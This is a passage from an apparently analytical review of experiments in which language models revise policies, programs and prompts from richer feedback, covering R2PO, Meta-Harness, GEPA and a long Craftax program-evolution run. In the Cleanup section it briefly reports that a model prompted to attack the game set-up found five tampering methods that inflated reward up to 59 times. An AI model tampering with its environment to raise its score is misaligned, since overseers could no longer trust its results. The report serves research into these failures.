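ThreeTraj gives the critic the traces of the best, worst and median rollouts. Abu Hara and colleagues found that the critic often centred its revision on the worst rollout, even when the policy almost always did well, so the three traces often didn't help it tell a typical failure from a rare one. Because of this salience bias, they left the worst rollout out of R2PO's evidence.

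In the test's version of Pong, an episode ends when the paddle misses the ball or has hit it three times, so the maximum return is 3. One policy averaged 2.95 over 20 rollouts, or 59 hits out of a possible 60, so one rollout had two hits and the other nineteen had three. The critic received traces with returns of 2, 3 and 3. In the worst one, the paddle never moved, and the critic concluded that the policy was too biased toward staying still. It changed six of the 18 parameters. The revised policy averaged 0.15, which is three hits in 20 episodes.

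The critic's explanation contains a second mistake. It describes the better rollouts as reaching "only" 3.0 and includes the claim that more movement should raise the average, although 3 is the maximum. Focusing on the worst trace may therefore have been only part of the cause.

Two other cases ended similarly. A CartPole policy had nineteen perfect rollouts of 500 steps and one of 446, and the critic's revision reduced its average from 497.30 to 9.55. In another Pong run, the critic described a failure as rare and limited to a single rollout, but still rebuilt the policy around it, and the average fell from 2.75 to 0.15. This suggests that statistics alone might not prevent such overreactions.

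To measure salience bias, Abu Hara and colleagues examined 1,000 ThreeTraj revisions on each of two tasks, CartPole and Pong. They counted a regression (a revision that lowered the score) as salience bias if the critic's reasoning mentioned the worst rollout and that rollout's return was strictly below the median. This definition fit 233 of 304 regressions on CartPole (76.6%) and 101 of 323 on Pong (31.3%).

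These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. In all 304 CartPole regressions, the worst return was below the median, so that part of the definition excluded nothing. The 76.6% is therefore just the share of harmful revisions in which the critic mentioned the worst rollout. Abu Hara and colleagues don't report that share for the 696 revisions that caused no harm. If it was similar, mentioning the worst rollout would have no connection to whether a revision caused harm.

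The Pong figures suggest that the critic tends to mention the worst rollout whether or not it is typical. In about 199 of the regressions, the worst return equalled the median, so the worst rollout was typical, and the critic mentioned it in at least 160 of them (80%). In the other 124 or so, the worst rollout was below the median, and the critic mentioned it in 101 (81%). These rates are consistent with the critic being unable to tell typical failures from unusual ones, but they don't show that its focus on the worst rollout caused the regressions.

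The Pong revisions can also be grouped by how the returns of the three rollouts compared. When the worst return equalled the median and the best was higher, revisions raised the average by 0.62. When the median equalled the best and only the worst was lower, revisions reduced it by 0.35. Salience bias would produce this pattern, but so would the limit on the score, since a policy that usually gets 3 can get much worse but has almost no room to improve.

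RepTraj offers a more direct check because its critic receives only one trace, with no worst case for contrast. It caused regressions in 29.3% of CartPole revisions, compared with 30.4% for ThreeTraj, and in 28.8% of Pong revisions, compared with 32.3%. Removing the extra traces therefore prevented few of the harmful revisions. RepTraj broke nearly optimal Pong policies more often, in 10.5% of revisions compared with 6.0% for ThreeTraj. ThreeTraj had the higher training average on six of the ten tasks, so including the extreme traces wasn't harmful overall.

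A simpler explanation for both variants is that each requires the critic to revise every policy, including those that need no revision. On CartPole, R2PO reduced regressions to 13.7%, which is 16.7 percentage points lower than ThreeTraj. Broken near-optimal policies fell by almost as much, from 18.6% to 2.1%. Under R2PO's rule, the critic is supposed to leave near-optimal policies unchanged. An unchanged policy that ties its earlier score also counts as an accepted revision, so the rule helps raise R2PO's acceptance rate, which was 86.3%.

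A drawback of R2PO's remedy is that the median trace of a mostly successful policy contains no failure. One CartPole policy lasted the full 500 steps in 15 of 20 rollouts and averaged 436. The critic received one of the successful traces, guessed at the cause of the failures and slightly changed two parameters. The revised policy averaged 173, and only the selection step prevented it from replacing the original.

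Researchers could isolate salience bias by taking a fixed set of strong policies and changing only which traces the critic sees, but none of these experiments does that.

### The known optimum and the standard algorithms

The rule for leaving good policies alone needs a threshold, and Abu Hara and colleagues set it near the highest return they thought achievable on each task. The prompts for both calls also state a target score. On a new problem, both numbers may be unknown. On FrozenLake, the stated target was a success rate of 1, which is impossible on slippery ice.

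Tests on CartPole and Pong measured how much the threshold matters. On CartPole, halving it reduced the training average from 474.67 to 446.05, and switching the rule off reduced it to 438.36. The standard deviation between runs rose from 16.90 to 63.90 without the rule. On Pong, the average changed little, from 2.51 to 2.40, but the standard deviation nearly tripled.

Abu Hara and colleagues conclude that most of R2PO's gain comes from the median trace and the statistics, with the rule adding stability. But on CartPole, R2PO without the rule was only 22 points ahead of RepTraj, 20 ahead of CriticOnly and 6 ahead of ThreeTraj. With ten runs each and so much variation between them, these differences could easily be chance. CartPole therefore gives no clear evidence that R2PO without the rule beats a good prompt with no rollouts.

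It is also somewhat unclear what the test changed. As written, the rule applies to policies that score at or above the threshold, so halving the threshold extends the rule to more policies. Abu Hara and colleagues describe this as weakening the rule. They say a threshold of minus infinity switches it off, but as written the rule would then apply to every policy.

All the policies are tiny. CartPole's has ten parameters, FrozenLake's has 16, Pong's has 18, and the continuous car task's has only three. A language model can read and rewrite all of a policy's parameters in one reply, which it couldn't do with a large neural network. The critic can also connect a parameter to an action, as it did when it changed the entry for square 10. In a neural network, one parameter usually affects behaviour in many situations.

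The comparison with standard algorithms is harder to interpret because those algorithms usually learn from far more experience than 4,000 episodes of these tasks provide. On the inverted pendulum, the agent earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up. The best standard algorithm there, TRPO, averaged 24 steps per episode, or roughly 97,000 steps in total, and its best score was 28. Zhou and colleagues obtained a best score of 571 from TRPO on the same task with 8,000 episodes, so TRPO's result depends heavily on the set-up.

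R2PO's tables also leave out evolution strategies, the kind of black-box method that Qiu and colleagues used on language models. Zhou and colleagues had tested two of these, along with tabu search, which uses a memory of past solutions to decide what to try next. On Swimmer, all three methods scored between 322 and 353, while R2PO's best score was 295. The three methods had twice as many episodes, so the comparison isn't fair, but their scores show that a learner can do very well on Swimmer without traces or a description. On the maze and the continuous car task, all three failed completely, while R2PO came close to the maximum.

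### Statistics without a trace

No ablation, including those in the appendix, gives the critic the statistics without a trace. R2PO also differs from RepTraj in several ways. It picks the median rollout instead of the one closest to the mean, adds statistics and the rule, and leaves past traces out of the history. The experiments therefore can't show whether the median trace adds anything to the statistics.

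*Privacy-Preserving Prompted Policy Search for Robotic Control* reports a separate re-test that comes closer to that comparison. It covers R2PO, ProPS and a version of ProPS with extra statistics, all using gpt-oss-20b. The extra statistics are either parts of the return, such as forward progress and the penalty for effort, or facts such as episode length and whether the agent succeeded. Each method had 50 model calls and five runs. The table gives the average best return on the seven tasks for which R2PO produced a result.

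| Task | ProPS | ProPS with statistics | R2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, 11 inputs | 448.2 | 475.9 | 443.7 |
| Humanoid, 26 inputs | 394.4 | 387.0 | 293.2 |
| Humanoid, 45 inputs | 307.4 | 326.4 | 260.9 |
| Acrobot | −77.6 | −71.6 | −83.5 |
| CartPole | 495.0 | 495.2 | 500.0 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | −0.60 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Highway driving | 122.6 | 151.5 | 146.2 |

R2PO beat ordinary ProPS on only two of the seven tasks, and ProPS with statistics beat R2PO on six. On three versions of a task with a four-legged robot, R2PO produced no result because a single trace was too long for the model's context. The same problem ended three of R2PO's five runs early on the largest humanoid task.

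The re-test probably understates R2PO's performance. R2PO averaged each policy's return over 20 episodes, while the ProPS versions appear to have used a single episode per policy, so one lucky episode could inflate their best returns. R2PO also had only 25 rounds of proposal and revision, a quarter of the number in the original experiments. The humanoid results also varied widely between runs.

The comparison between the two versions of ProPS doesn't have the problem of unequal averaging. Adding statistics improved the average on nine of ten tasks, with the clearest gains in highway driving and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-link arm. A model can therefore benefit from information beyond the return without seeing any traces. However, the statistics differed from R2PO's, and there was no separate critic. Measuring what the trace itself adds would require rerunning R2PO without the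 median trace and with everything else unchanged.

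## Controlled comparisons on programs written by language models

In R2PO's tests, a policy was a short list of numbers. A language model can also write a policy as a program with branches and memory, so a single revision can change the whole strategy. Several experiments vary what the model is told about each program's results and keep most of the set-up the same. They give a clearer test of how much extra feedback helps, though many also change something else.

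### Too few cleaners or too many

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses two games in which ten agents, all running the same program, collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps. In Gathering, apples grow back every 25 steps, and an agent can temporarily remove a rival by hitting it twice with a beam. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river is fairly clean. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time it uses the cleaning beam, so an agent that cleans gives up some of its own reward to help apples grow for everyone.

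A language model wrote a program and then revised it three times. With reward-only feedback, the model received its previous code and the mean return per agent. With fuller feedback, it also received four social metrics and their definitions. The prompt asked for the highest possible return in both cases. If $R_i$ is the return of agent $i$, $N$ the number of agents and $H$ the number of steps, the metrics are:

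- Efficiency, the total reward per step: $U = \frac{1}{H}\sum_i R_i$.
- Equality, which is 1 when all agents earn the same: $E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}|R_i - R_j|}{2N\sum_i R_i}$.
- Sustainability, the average step at which agents collect their rewards. A high value means that apples last.
- Peace, the average number of agents in play.

With these settings, efficiency is the mean return per agent divided by 100, so any information beyond the return comes from the other three measures.

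In Cleanup, the total reward rises with the number of cleaners up to a point and then falls. Suppose that under one program nobody cleans, and each agent collects 100 apples in the first 300 steps before pollution stops apples from growing. The mean return is 100, equality is 1 and sustainability is about 150. Under a second program, five agents clean so much that each ends with a return of −100, the other five end with 300, and everyone collects apples throughout. The mean return is again 100, but equality is 0 and sustainability is about 500. The first program needs more cleaning and the second needs less. Gallego introduced the term feedback aliasing for this situation.

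The table gives efficiency, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Game | Model | Reward only | Reward and metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |
| Cleanup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Gathering | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) |
| Gathering | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) |

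Gallego's explanation is that in Gathering, the agents mainly need to stop getting in each other's way, so a low return already indicates what to change. The programs fit this explanation. When given the metrics, the models wrote Cleanup programs that assign more cleaners as pollution rises, but when given only the reward, they wrote programs with fixed cleaning roles.

The evidence is thin, though, because each condition had only three runs and the Cleanup ranges overlap for both models. Gemini's Gathering scores hardly vary, so its programs may have been close to the best possible, leaving little room for feedback to help. The definitions alone might also have had an effect, since words like "equality" and "sustainability" could steer a model towards cooperation. A control with the same definitions but scrambled values would separate this effect from that of the values.

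Extra metrics also don't protect against a program that tampers with the game. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the set-up, it found five ways to do so. The attacks raised the reward by up to 59 times and improved the measured social metrics as well.

### Summaries and raw logs

The social metrics work as a summary because researchers already knew what tends to go wrong in such games. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied programs whose faults are harder to anticipate. A harness is the code around a language model that determines what the model stores, retrieves and is shown at each step. In the main test, the model in the harness, gpt-oss-120b, classified texts such as symptom descriptions and legal cases after receiving labelled examples one at a time. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, wrote and revised the harnesses.

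The researchers varied what the coding agent could read about earlier harnesses. The table gives the accuracy of the median and best harness from each condition.

| Evidence about earlier harnesses | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With raw traces, the median harness beat the best one from either of the other conditions. Scores alone helped very little compared with sampling new harnesses independently and without history, which gave a median of 34.0% and a best of 44.2%. The harnesses within a search build on one another, so they aren't independent trials, but a gap of 15 points is large.

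A separate search on programming tasks shows how the agent used the logs. Two early candidates scored worse than their predecessors. The agent noticed that both combined a structural fix with the same change to the prompt, so it tested the structural fixes without the prompt change. After more failures, it tried a safer addition, which produced the best candidate of the run.

R2PO's results seem to conflict with this, since its critic did best with one median trace and a few statistics. But that critic was gpt-oss-20b, a much weaker model than Opus 4.6, and it received all its evidence in a single prompt, so it couldn't skip a trace or look up a detail. The Meta-Harness agent searched a folder of files with ordinary commands. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round, and a single evaluation could produce 10 million tokens of logs. No prompt could hold that much,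 so an agent that chooses what to read largely avoids the context limit that stopped R2PO on long robot traces. Lee and colleagues think this way of working became practical only around early 2026, as coding agents improved.

The summaries differed as well. In R2PO, a program calculated exact statistics about a policy with few parts. In Meta-Harness, a language model wrote prose summaries before anyone knew which details would matter. These summaries described programs in which a choice can cause a failure many steps later.

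The two results are therefore compatible, but neither experiment varied the model that read the traces. Lee and colleagues tested only one coding agent. R2PO's lead over the version with three traces also came partly from its rule for leaving good policies unchanged, so the case for compact evidence is weaker than the case for raw traces. Giving a strong coding agent R2PO's full logs would be a direct test.

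### Failure reports and images for control programs

Control tasks allow a comparison with standard reinforcement learning. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write programs that land a simulated spacecraft. A landing earns 100 to 140 points, a crash loses 100, and using fuel loses a few. An episode counts as a success if its total reward is at least 200.

The comparison covered three ways of prompting a language model to revise programs. FunSearch lists earlier programs from worse to better and requests the next improvement. EoH uses five kinds of edit. EvoEngineer adds episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task to the prompt. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained a neural network for a million steps.

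| Method | Model calls | Mean reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9.1 ± 33.8 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6.2 ± 51.2 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 66.6 ± 56.1 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% |
| PPO | none | 214 ± 27 | 60% |

Guo and colleagues credit the richer context for EvoEngineer's lead over the other two methods. But the hints are advice about the task, not evidence about behaviour, and the three methods also use different kinds of edit. With five runs each, the lead is only about two standard errors, assuming the ± figures are standard deviations.

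The last two rows show the reversal mentioned earlier, with the program succeeding more often but PPO earning the higher mean reward. The program's successes contribute at least 0.7 × 200 = 140 to its mean of 143.6, so its failed episodes averaged 12 at most. If successful landings averaged 240 for both policies, the program's failures would average about −81, far below the 200-point threshold, while PPO's would average about 175 and often be near misses. Guo and colleagues describe the evolved programs as either succeeding decisively or failing completely, which makes it hard to call the program safer based on its success rate. The 70% success rate also comes from a single best program, with no measure of spread. If both rates came from ten episodes, the number used to score programs during the search, they differ by one landing.

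Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *HuGo*, isolate the evidence more carefully and add images. A language model, gpt-5.4, writes programs for a humanoid robot. The program sets the walking direction, hand positions and body height, and a fixed controller moves the joints. Each revision follows the same steps:

1. The system runs the program from 100 starting positions and picks the first failed run.
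2. The model writes a short analysis program for that run, which produces a numerical summary and selects key moments.
3. The model reads the summary, samples from the trace and up to ten video frames, then writes a diagnosis. It doesn't have the success rate at this point.
4. The model edits the code. The system keeps the edit only if the success rate rises.

The recorded numbers give the positions of the robot's base, hands and surrounding objects, but not its full posture. If the robot leans off balance while reaching for a button, the numbers don't reveal it, but a picture makes it obvious. (A log of the torso's tilt would reveal it too, so the gap lies in what the designers chose to record.)

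To measure how much the images help, the researchers started from programs that almost always failed and varied the evidence used to diagnose the failures. The table gives success rates after revision, averaged over five runs per task.

| Evidence | Narrow gates | Push button | Push box | Lift box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 47.0% | 53.2% | 19.6% | 1.4% | 30.3% |
| Evenly spaced frames | 52.4% | 55.4% | 1.8% | 13.0% | 30.6% |
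| Selected key frames | 56.6% | 45.6% | 5.4% | 20.2% | 32.0% |
| Both kinds of frame | 56.8% | 75.8% | 42.4% | 35.6% | 52.6% |

With either kind of frame alone, the average was almost the same as with numbers alone. Only using both kinds together did clearly better, by about 22 points. Choi and colleagues argue that a diagnosis needs both the general course of a run and its decisive moments. That is plausible, but results varied greatly between runs, and the gain is only a little over two standard errors.

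HuGo bases its diagnosis on a single failed run, which R2PO avoids because of salience bias. The risk is smaller in this test because the starting programs failed nearly every time, so a failed run was typical.

A model given a complete record can still misdiagnose a failure. In the box-lifting task, the robot's arms swept against the box and pushed it off its stand. The model identified that the box had fallen but didn't connect this with the path of the arms, so its revisions never addressed the cause. After the researchers added a short hint about geometry, the success rate with one of the two controllers rose from 24.9% to 72.3%. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) describes a failure that came after a correct diagnosis. A coding agent stacking cubes identified that the gripper was touching the target cube, but never found a way to place the cube without that contact.

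Reading behaviour on a physical robot revealed a fault that simulation couldn't have shown. One button-pushing program succeeded in 90% of simulated runs but only 20% of real ones, because the hand stopped a few centimetres short. Three accepted revisions based on real runs raised its real success rate to 90%, with ten trials per candidate.

### Text feedback compared with reinforcement learning

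Language models can also revise prompts, and several studies compare this directly with GRPO. In Agrawal, Tan and colleagues' *GEPA* (2025), a model reads complete traces from a few examples, their scores, and any text the evaluator produced, such as a compiler error or a list of failed requirements. It then rewrites one of the system's prompts. If the new prompt scores better than the old one on those examples, it joins a pool. GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those with the best score on at least one validation example, so a prompt with a mediocre average score can still be chosen.

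*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler loop. The model revises the best version so far, and an evaluator compares the two versions, picks the better one and explains why. The explanations accumulate whether or not the revision is better.

The table compares test scores on six tasks, all obtained with the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3. The first four tasks are answering questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), following instructions (IFBench), checking claims (HoVer) and protecting private data (PUPA). The last two are mathematics tasks. Feedback Descent has results for only the first four.

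| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | |

GEPA averaged 54.9 over the six tasks, compared with 48.9 for GRPO. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, while GEPA found its best IFBench prompt after 678, about 35 times fewer. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, by about two of the 30 competition problems.

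This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because GRPO receives only scores and changes the model's parameters, while GEPA receives text, changes a prompt and maintains a varied pool of candidates. (In the main comparison, GRPO trained a small set of added parameters, but full training gave a similar result.) When Agrawal and colleagues always revised the prompt with the highest average score and kept everything else fixed, the gain over the starting prompts on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1, and IFBench ended below its starting score. About half of GEPA's improvement on these tasks therefore depends on how it picks the next prompt.

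Results also depend on what the model revises. Gallego ran GEPA, a prompt optimizer, on Cleanup with the scalar reward as its only feedback. It reached an efficiency of 0.77, compared with 1.79 when the same model revised the program itself from the same kind of feedback.

Feedback Descent's experiments on drug-like molecules include a more direct test of the text. The aim is to find a molecule that binds strongly to a given protein and also resembles a usable drug. The score is

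$$s = -\text{Vina} - 10(1 - \text{QED}),$$

where Vina is a simulated binding score, more negative for stronger binding, and QED measures drug-likeness from 0 to 1. An example in Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* shows how much this total hides. One molecule scores 5.04 and another 4.24, yet the second one binds better. The first has no basic amine, a chemical group that helps the second attach to the protein. A chemist who knew this would keep the first molecule's frame and add an amine, an idea that the two totals don't suggest.

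Lee and colleagues varied the feedback on six proteins and averaged the best scores.

| Feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full explanations | 9.91 |
| Only whether the new molecule was better | 8.17 |
| None, with independent samples | 8.13 |
| Explanations attached to the wrong molecules | 7.81 |

The last row rules out the possibility that the loop works merely because the prompt contains a lot of chemistry. In that row, the search was the same and the explanations were real but described other molecules, and the result was worse than with no feedback. Because wrong explanations can mislead, the gap of 1.74 between the first two rows is a fairer measure of what the text adds. Full explanations gave better results on all six proteins, although one protein accounts for almost half of the total gap.

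The second condition gives the model one bit per molecule, which is less information than the score, so even that gap doesn't show how explanations compare with a scalar reward. REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method built for molecules, learns from the full score and averaged 8.90. A statistical search method that models molecules as graphs reached 9.46. Methods designed to learn from scores can evidently do much better than a language model told only "better" or "worse". The explanations also include chemical properties and similar compounds from databases, so part of the gain comes from outside knowledge that no record of the molecule's performance would provide.

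### Separating the feedback from the search

GEPA and Feedback Descent both revise a successful earlier version, so their results could come from the feedback, from building on past successes, or from both. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, varied these two factors separately in 1,750 preregistered runs. Each revision starts either from the original prompt or program, called the seed, or from the best version so far. Both arrangements have the same limit on evaluations and return the best version found.

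They also varied how much information about failures the model received. The table gives average accuracy on new examples across seven tasks, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the revisions.

| Feedback in each round | Restart from the seed | Edit the best version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | not tested |
| First four failures | 63.3% | 94.6% |
| Four varied failures | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| Four random examples, passed or failed | 68.6% | 88.6% |
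| Summary of all failures, without answers | 67.1% | 86.4% |
| Summary of all failures, with answers | 78.9% | 92.8% |

Editing the best version added 23.8 points on average across the four main kinds of feedback. Wider feedback helped a lot when each revision restarted from the seed. There, giving a full summary with answers scored 15.6 points higher than giving the first four failures. When revisions built on one another, the summary ended 1.8 points behind, a difference that could easily be chance. On the five tasks with room for improvement, it led by 17 points after two revisions, but the lead had disappeared by the fourth.

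These results don't show that feedback hardly matters, because editing the best version also changes the feedback. Once a revision fixes the first four failures, the model sees four others. On those five tasks, it eventually saw between 46% and 86% of the examples this way. When it restarted each time, it saw the same four failures in every round. Part of the apparent effect of the search therefore comes from seeing more failures over several rounds. Yang and Shi acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. They also have no runs that edit the best version without any feedback, so the experiment can't show how much seeing four failures helps when the model edits that version.

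The tasks favour building up knowledge gradually, because the researchers had left rules or label names out of the seed in six of the seven. On two public tests, editing the best version added only 8.8 points. Using the larger GPT-4.1 to write the revisions brought no gain either, and wider feedback then scored 5.7 points lower than feedback showing only the first four failures. A modestly larger model is evidently not enough to reproduce the benefit that the Meta-Harness agent got from its logs.

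A narrow sample of failures can even lower accuracy. On a task that asks for a program to convert written durations into seconds, restarting from the seed gave 63.3% accuracy with no feedback and 56.2% with the first four failures. The model wrote code for the formats in those four examples instead of the more general code it would otherwise have written. This resembles salience bias, but here the examples were incomplete.

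In one of the public tests, the task is to sort bank customers' questions under twelve labels that appear only in the feedback. GEPA scored 66.4%, compared with 37.2% for Yang and Shi's simpler method, which edits the best version using the first four failures. The difference came largely from GEPA's instructions, which tell the model to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. When Yang and Shi added one sentence to that effect to their own method, it reached 85.6% with less than half of GEPA's tokens. The same sentence reduced accuracy by 6.1 points on the other public test, where the seed already listed all the possible answers. Text feedback can therefore help by passing on the expected answers rather than by diagnosing behaviour. This may also explain some of GEPA's advantage over GRPO.

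*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) keeps the search fixed and changes only the feedback. It starts with AdaEvolve, a search method that gives the model earlier programs and their overall scores. It then adds a step after each evaluation that compares the new program with its parent, lists the functions and constants that changed, and records the change in every metric. A program does all of this, so no language model has to judge what an edit achieved.

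The new method was tested on programs that find and rank documents, using twelve sets of difficult search questions. A standard measure of ranking quality, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.323 to 0.346, and the average was higher on nine of the twelve sets. On ten of them, the new method matched AdaEvolve's final training score after a median of 31 of the 100 rounds. In an ablation on three sets, AdaEvolve scored 0.358, adding the separate metrics raised the score to 0.382, and linking them to the edited parts raised it to 0.403. Each figure averages three runs per set, and on one of the sets the separate metrics did better without the links.

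Better feedback helped even though the search already built on earlier programs. The metrics also measure different stages of the program, such as how many relevant documents it retrieves and how well it ranks them. A low final score could come from either stage, another case of feedback aliasing. On a geometry puzzle with only one score, packing circles into a square, the addition made no difference (2.617 compared with 2.619). On a signal-filtering task with competing goals, it raised the average from 0.651 to 0.698. This pattern matches the contrast between Cleanup and Gathering.

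Even with better feedback, the search still optimized the score it was given. The metrics included the number of tokens each search query used, but the score did not. The resulting programs used 71,800 tokens per query, compared with 53,700 for AdaEvolve's. When Lin and colleagues added token use to the score, both methods found programs that used six to seven times fewer tokens. Those found with fuller feedback used 11% fewer tokens than AdaEvolve's and ranked documents slightly better.

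## One long development run in the game Craftax

In the Cleanup experiment, a language model revised each program three times. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) describes a much longer development of one program, in which coding agents worked with five successive kinds of feedback. After ten rounds with only whole-episode results as feedback, the program reached the game's last floor in 0.29% of new worlds, while the final version reached it in 50.49%.

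### The task

Craftax is a survival game on a grid, roughly a two-dimensional Minecraft with dungeons. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) designed it as a test for reinforcement learning. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and armour, eats, drinks, sleeps and fights its way down through nine floors, numbered 0 to 8. Each episode takes place in a newly generated world and lasts at most 100,000 actions. The agent sees only its surroundings. It earns between 1 and 8 points the first time it completes each achievement, and gains or loses a little as its health changes. The maximum is 226 points.

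In the designers' tests, standard algorithms almost never reached floor 2 after a billion actions of training. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) still knew of no method that had solved the game, and suggested in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that its achievements may be too sparse or too poor a signal.

Gallego's policy is a C program that makes no language model calls while it plays. Codex running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and tested its revisions. These coding agents could read the game's source code and restore saved games, but the program receives only what a player would see.

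An arrival rate of 0.29% means that six of 2,048 test episodes reach the last floor. An edit to the code for floor 7 therefore leaves nearly every episode unchanged and hardly moves the mean return. Even an edit that doubled the arrivals from six to twelve would be hard to distinguish from luck. The return is also subject to feedback aliasing, since a death on floor 5 may result from poor fighting there or from the agent's failure to make armour thousands of actions earlier.

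### Five kinds of feedback

After development ended, Gallego ran 25 saved versions of the program on the same 2,048 worlds, none of which the coding agents had used. The table shows the last version from each stage. Token counts are cumulative and cover the coding agents' output.

| Feedback | Version | Reached last floor | Beat final boss | Mean return | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode outcomes | Round 10 | 0.29% | 0.05% | 84.5 | 0.74 million |
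| Pass rates per floor | Round 13 | 10.45% | 0.88% | 134.2 | 2.76 million |
| Restarts from saved states | Round 14 | 15.09% | 1.81% | 144.7 | 4.28 million |
| Persistent goals | Round 16 | 30.18% | 5.71% | 153.2 | 7.73 million |
| Belief audits, with further work on goals | Final | 50.49% | 8.94% | 167.0 | 11.80 million |

In the first stage, the coding agents compared the old and new programs over complete episodes. They used the return for four rounds and then the share of episodes that reached the deepest floor so far. The mean return rose from 56 to 84 in those four rounds and stayed there for six more.

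The next stage used the fact that the chance of reaching floor 8 is a product of eight smaller chances. If $E_k$ means reaching floor $k$, then

$$\Pr(E_8) = \prod_{k=0}^{7} \Pr(E_{k+1} \mid E_k).$$

If the program were equally likely to pass each of the eight floors before the last, reaching the last floor in 0.29% of episodes would mean passing each one about 48% of the time, and reaching it in 50.49% would mean about 92%. In rounds 11 to 13, separate coding agents worked on separate floors. An edit for one floor had to leave the program's actions unchanged until the program reached that floor. The edit's score was the share of episodes reaching that floor that went on to the next. Arrivals at the last floor rose to 4.74% after one round and 10.45% after three.

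In round 14, the coding agents began testing edits from saved games instead of replaying the early game each time. They ran the program on 16,384 worlds and saved the complete game at each new milestone, including the upcoming random numbers and the program's memory. They then ran the old and new programs from the same saved point and counted how often each reached floor 8. An edit that got the player to the next floor in poor condition no longer had an advantage, and arrivals at floor 8 rose to 15.09%.

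Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, had already restored saved states to explore difficult Atari games, whereas Gallego restored them to compare edits. Also in Craftax, Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SCALAR*, trained neural policies that reached floor 2 in 9.1% of episodes with restarts and 1.3% without, averaged over five training runs. However, when 99.9% of episodes restarted from the saved point, success was 12 to 18 percentage points higher in training than in evaluation, probably because the policies had adapted to particular layouts. Gallego's saved states have a related weakness, because they contain only situations that the old program gets into. The coding agents therefore tested each merged program on fresh worlds and saved new states after changing the early game.

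Dividing the work by floor also left no coding agent responsible for trips back to earlier floors, for instance to fetch food. About a third of the episodes that reached floor 7, the Ice Realm, ended with the agent dying on such a trip. In round 15, Gallego made these trips a separate goal and assigned a coding agent to them. The pass rate for the Ice Realm rose from 41% to 64%, and arrivals at the last floor rose to 28.08%. In round 16, the program gained a persistent record of its goals, which let it resume exploring after a trip, and arrivals reached 30.18%. Most of this stage's gain therefore came from dividing the work differently.

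The fifth kind of feedback checks the program's estimates of hidden values, such as when an enemy will next attack. The simulator holds the true values, so a coding agent can measure the error at every step. If an edit adds a new estimate but the program doesn't act on it, the program plays identically before and after the edit, so chance doesn't affect the comparison. Once the program acts on the estimate, the edit has to pass the same test on final arrivals as any other edit.

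One such audit showed that the program didn't predict shots fired at point-blank range. Fixing this reduced unpredicted hits from 1,778 to 825 over 400 continuations. The fix and a filter that blocks actions the program predicts to be fatal together raised arrivals to 36.23%. Gallego tested the two changes only as a pair, so the share of the gain due to better prediction is unknown. Later work combined the audits with new goals and multi-floor code modules for navigation, supplies, combat and equipment, so the rise from 30.18% to 50.49% is not the effect of belief audits alone.

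The final program's mean return is about three quarters of the maximum. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra chose every action itself and scored 51.4% of the maximum in a single exploratory episode. That model had no chance to practise, while Gallego's program was developed using millions of tokens of work on this one game.

### What a completed subgoal is worth

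From round 14 on, the coding agents judged edits by what happened afterwards. Gallego calls this continuation value. Suppose the program pursues a subgoal for $\tau$ actions, starting with $b$ actions left in the episode. The value of doing so is

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_S + \mathbf{1}_C\, H(h', b-\tau)\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_S$ is 1 if the agent achieves the final goal during the attempt, and $\mathbf{1}_C$ is 1 if the attempt ends with the agent alive and the final goal not yet achieved. $H$ is the existing program's chance of achieving the final goal from that point, given the history $h'$ and the remaining actions.

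Suppose one way of fetching supplies works 90% of the time but leaves the agent so weak that its chance of final success is 0.2. Its value is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Another way works only 80% of the time but leaves a 0.5 chance, so its value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A score for completing the subgoal would favour the worse option. (The example ignores failed attempts that the agent survives, which the formula would also credit.)

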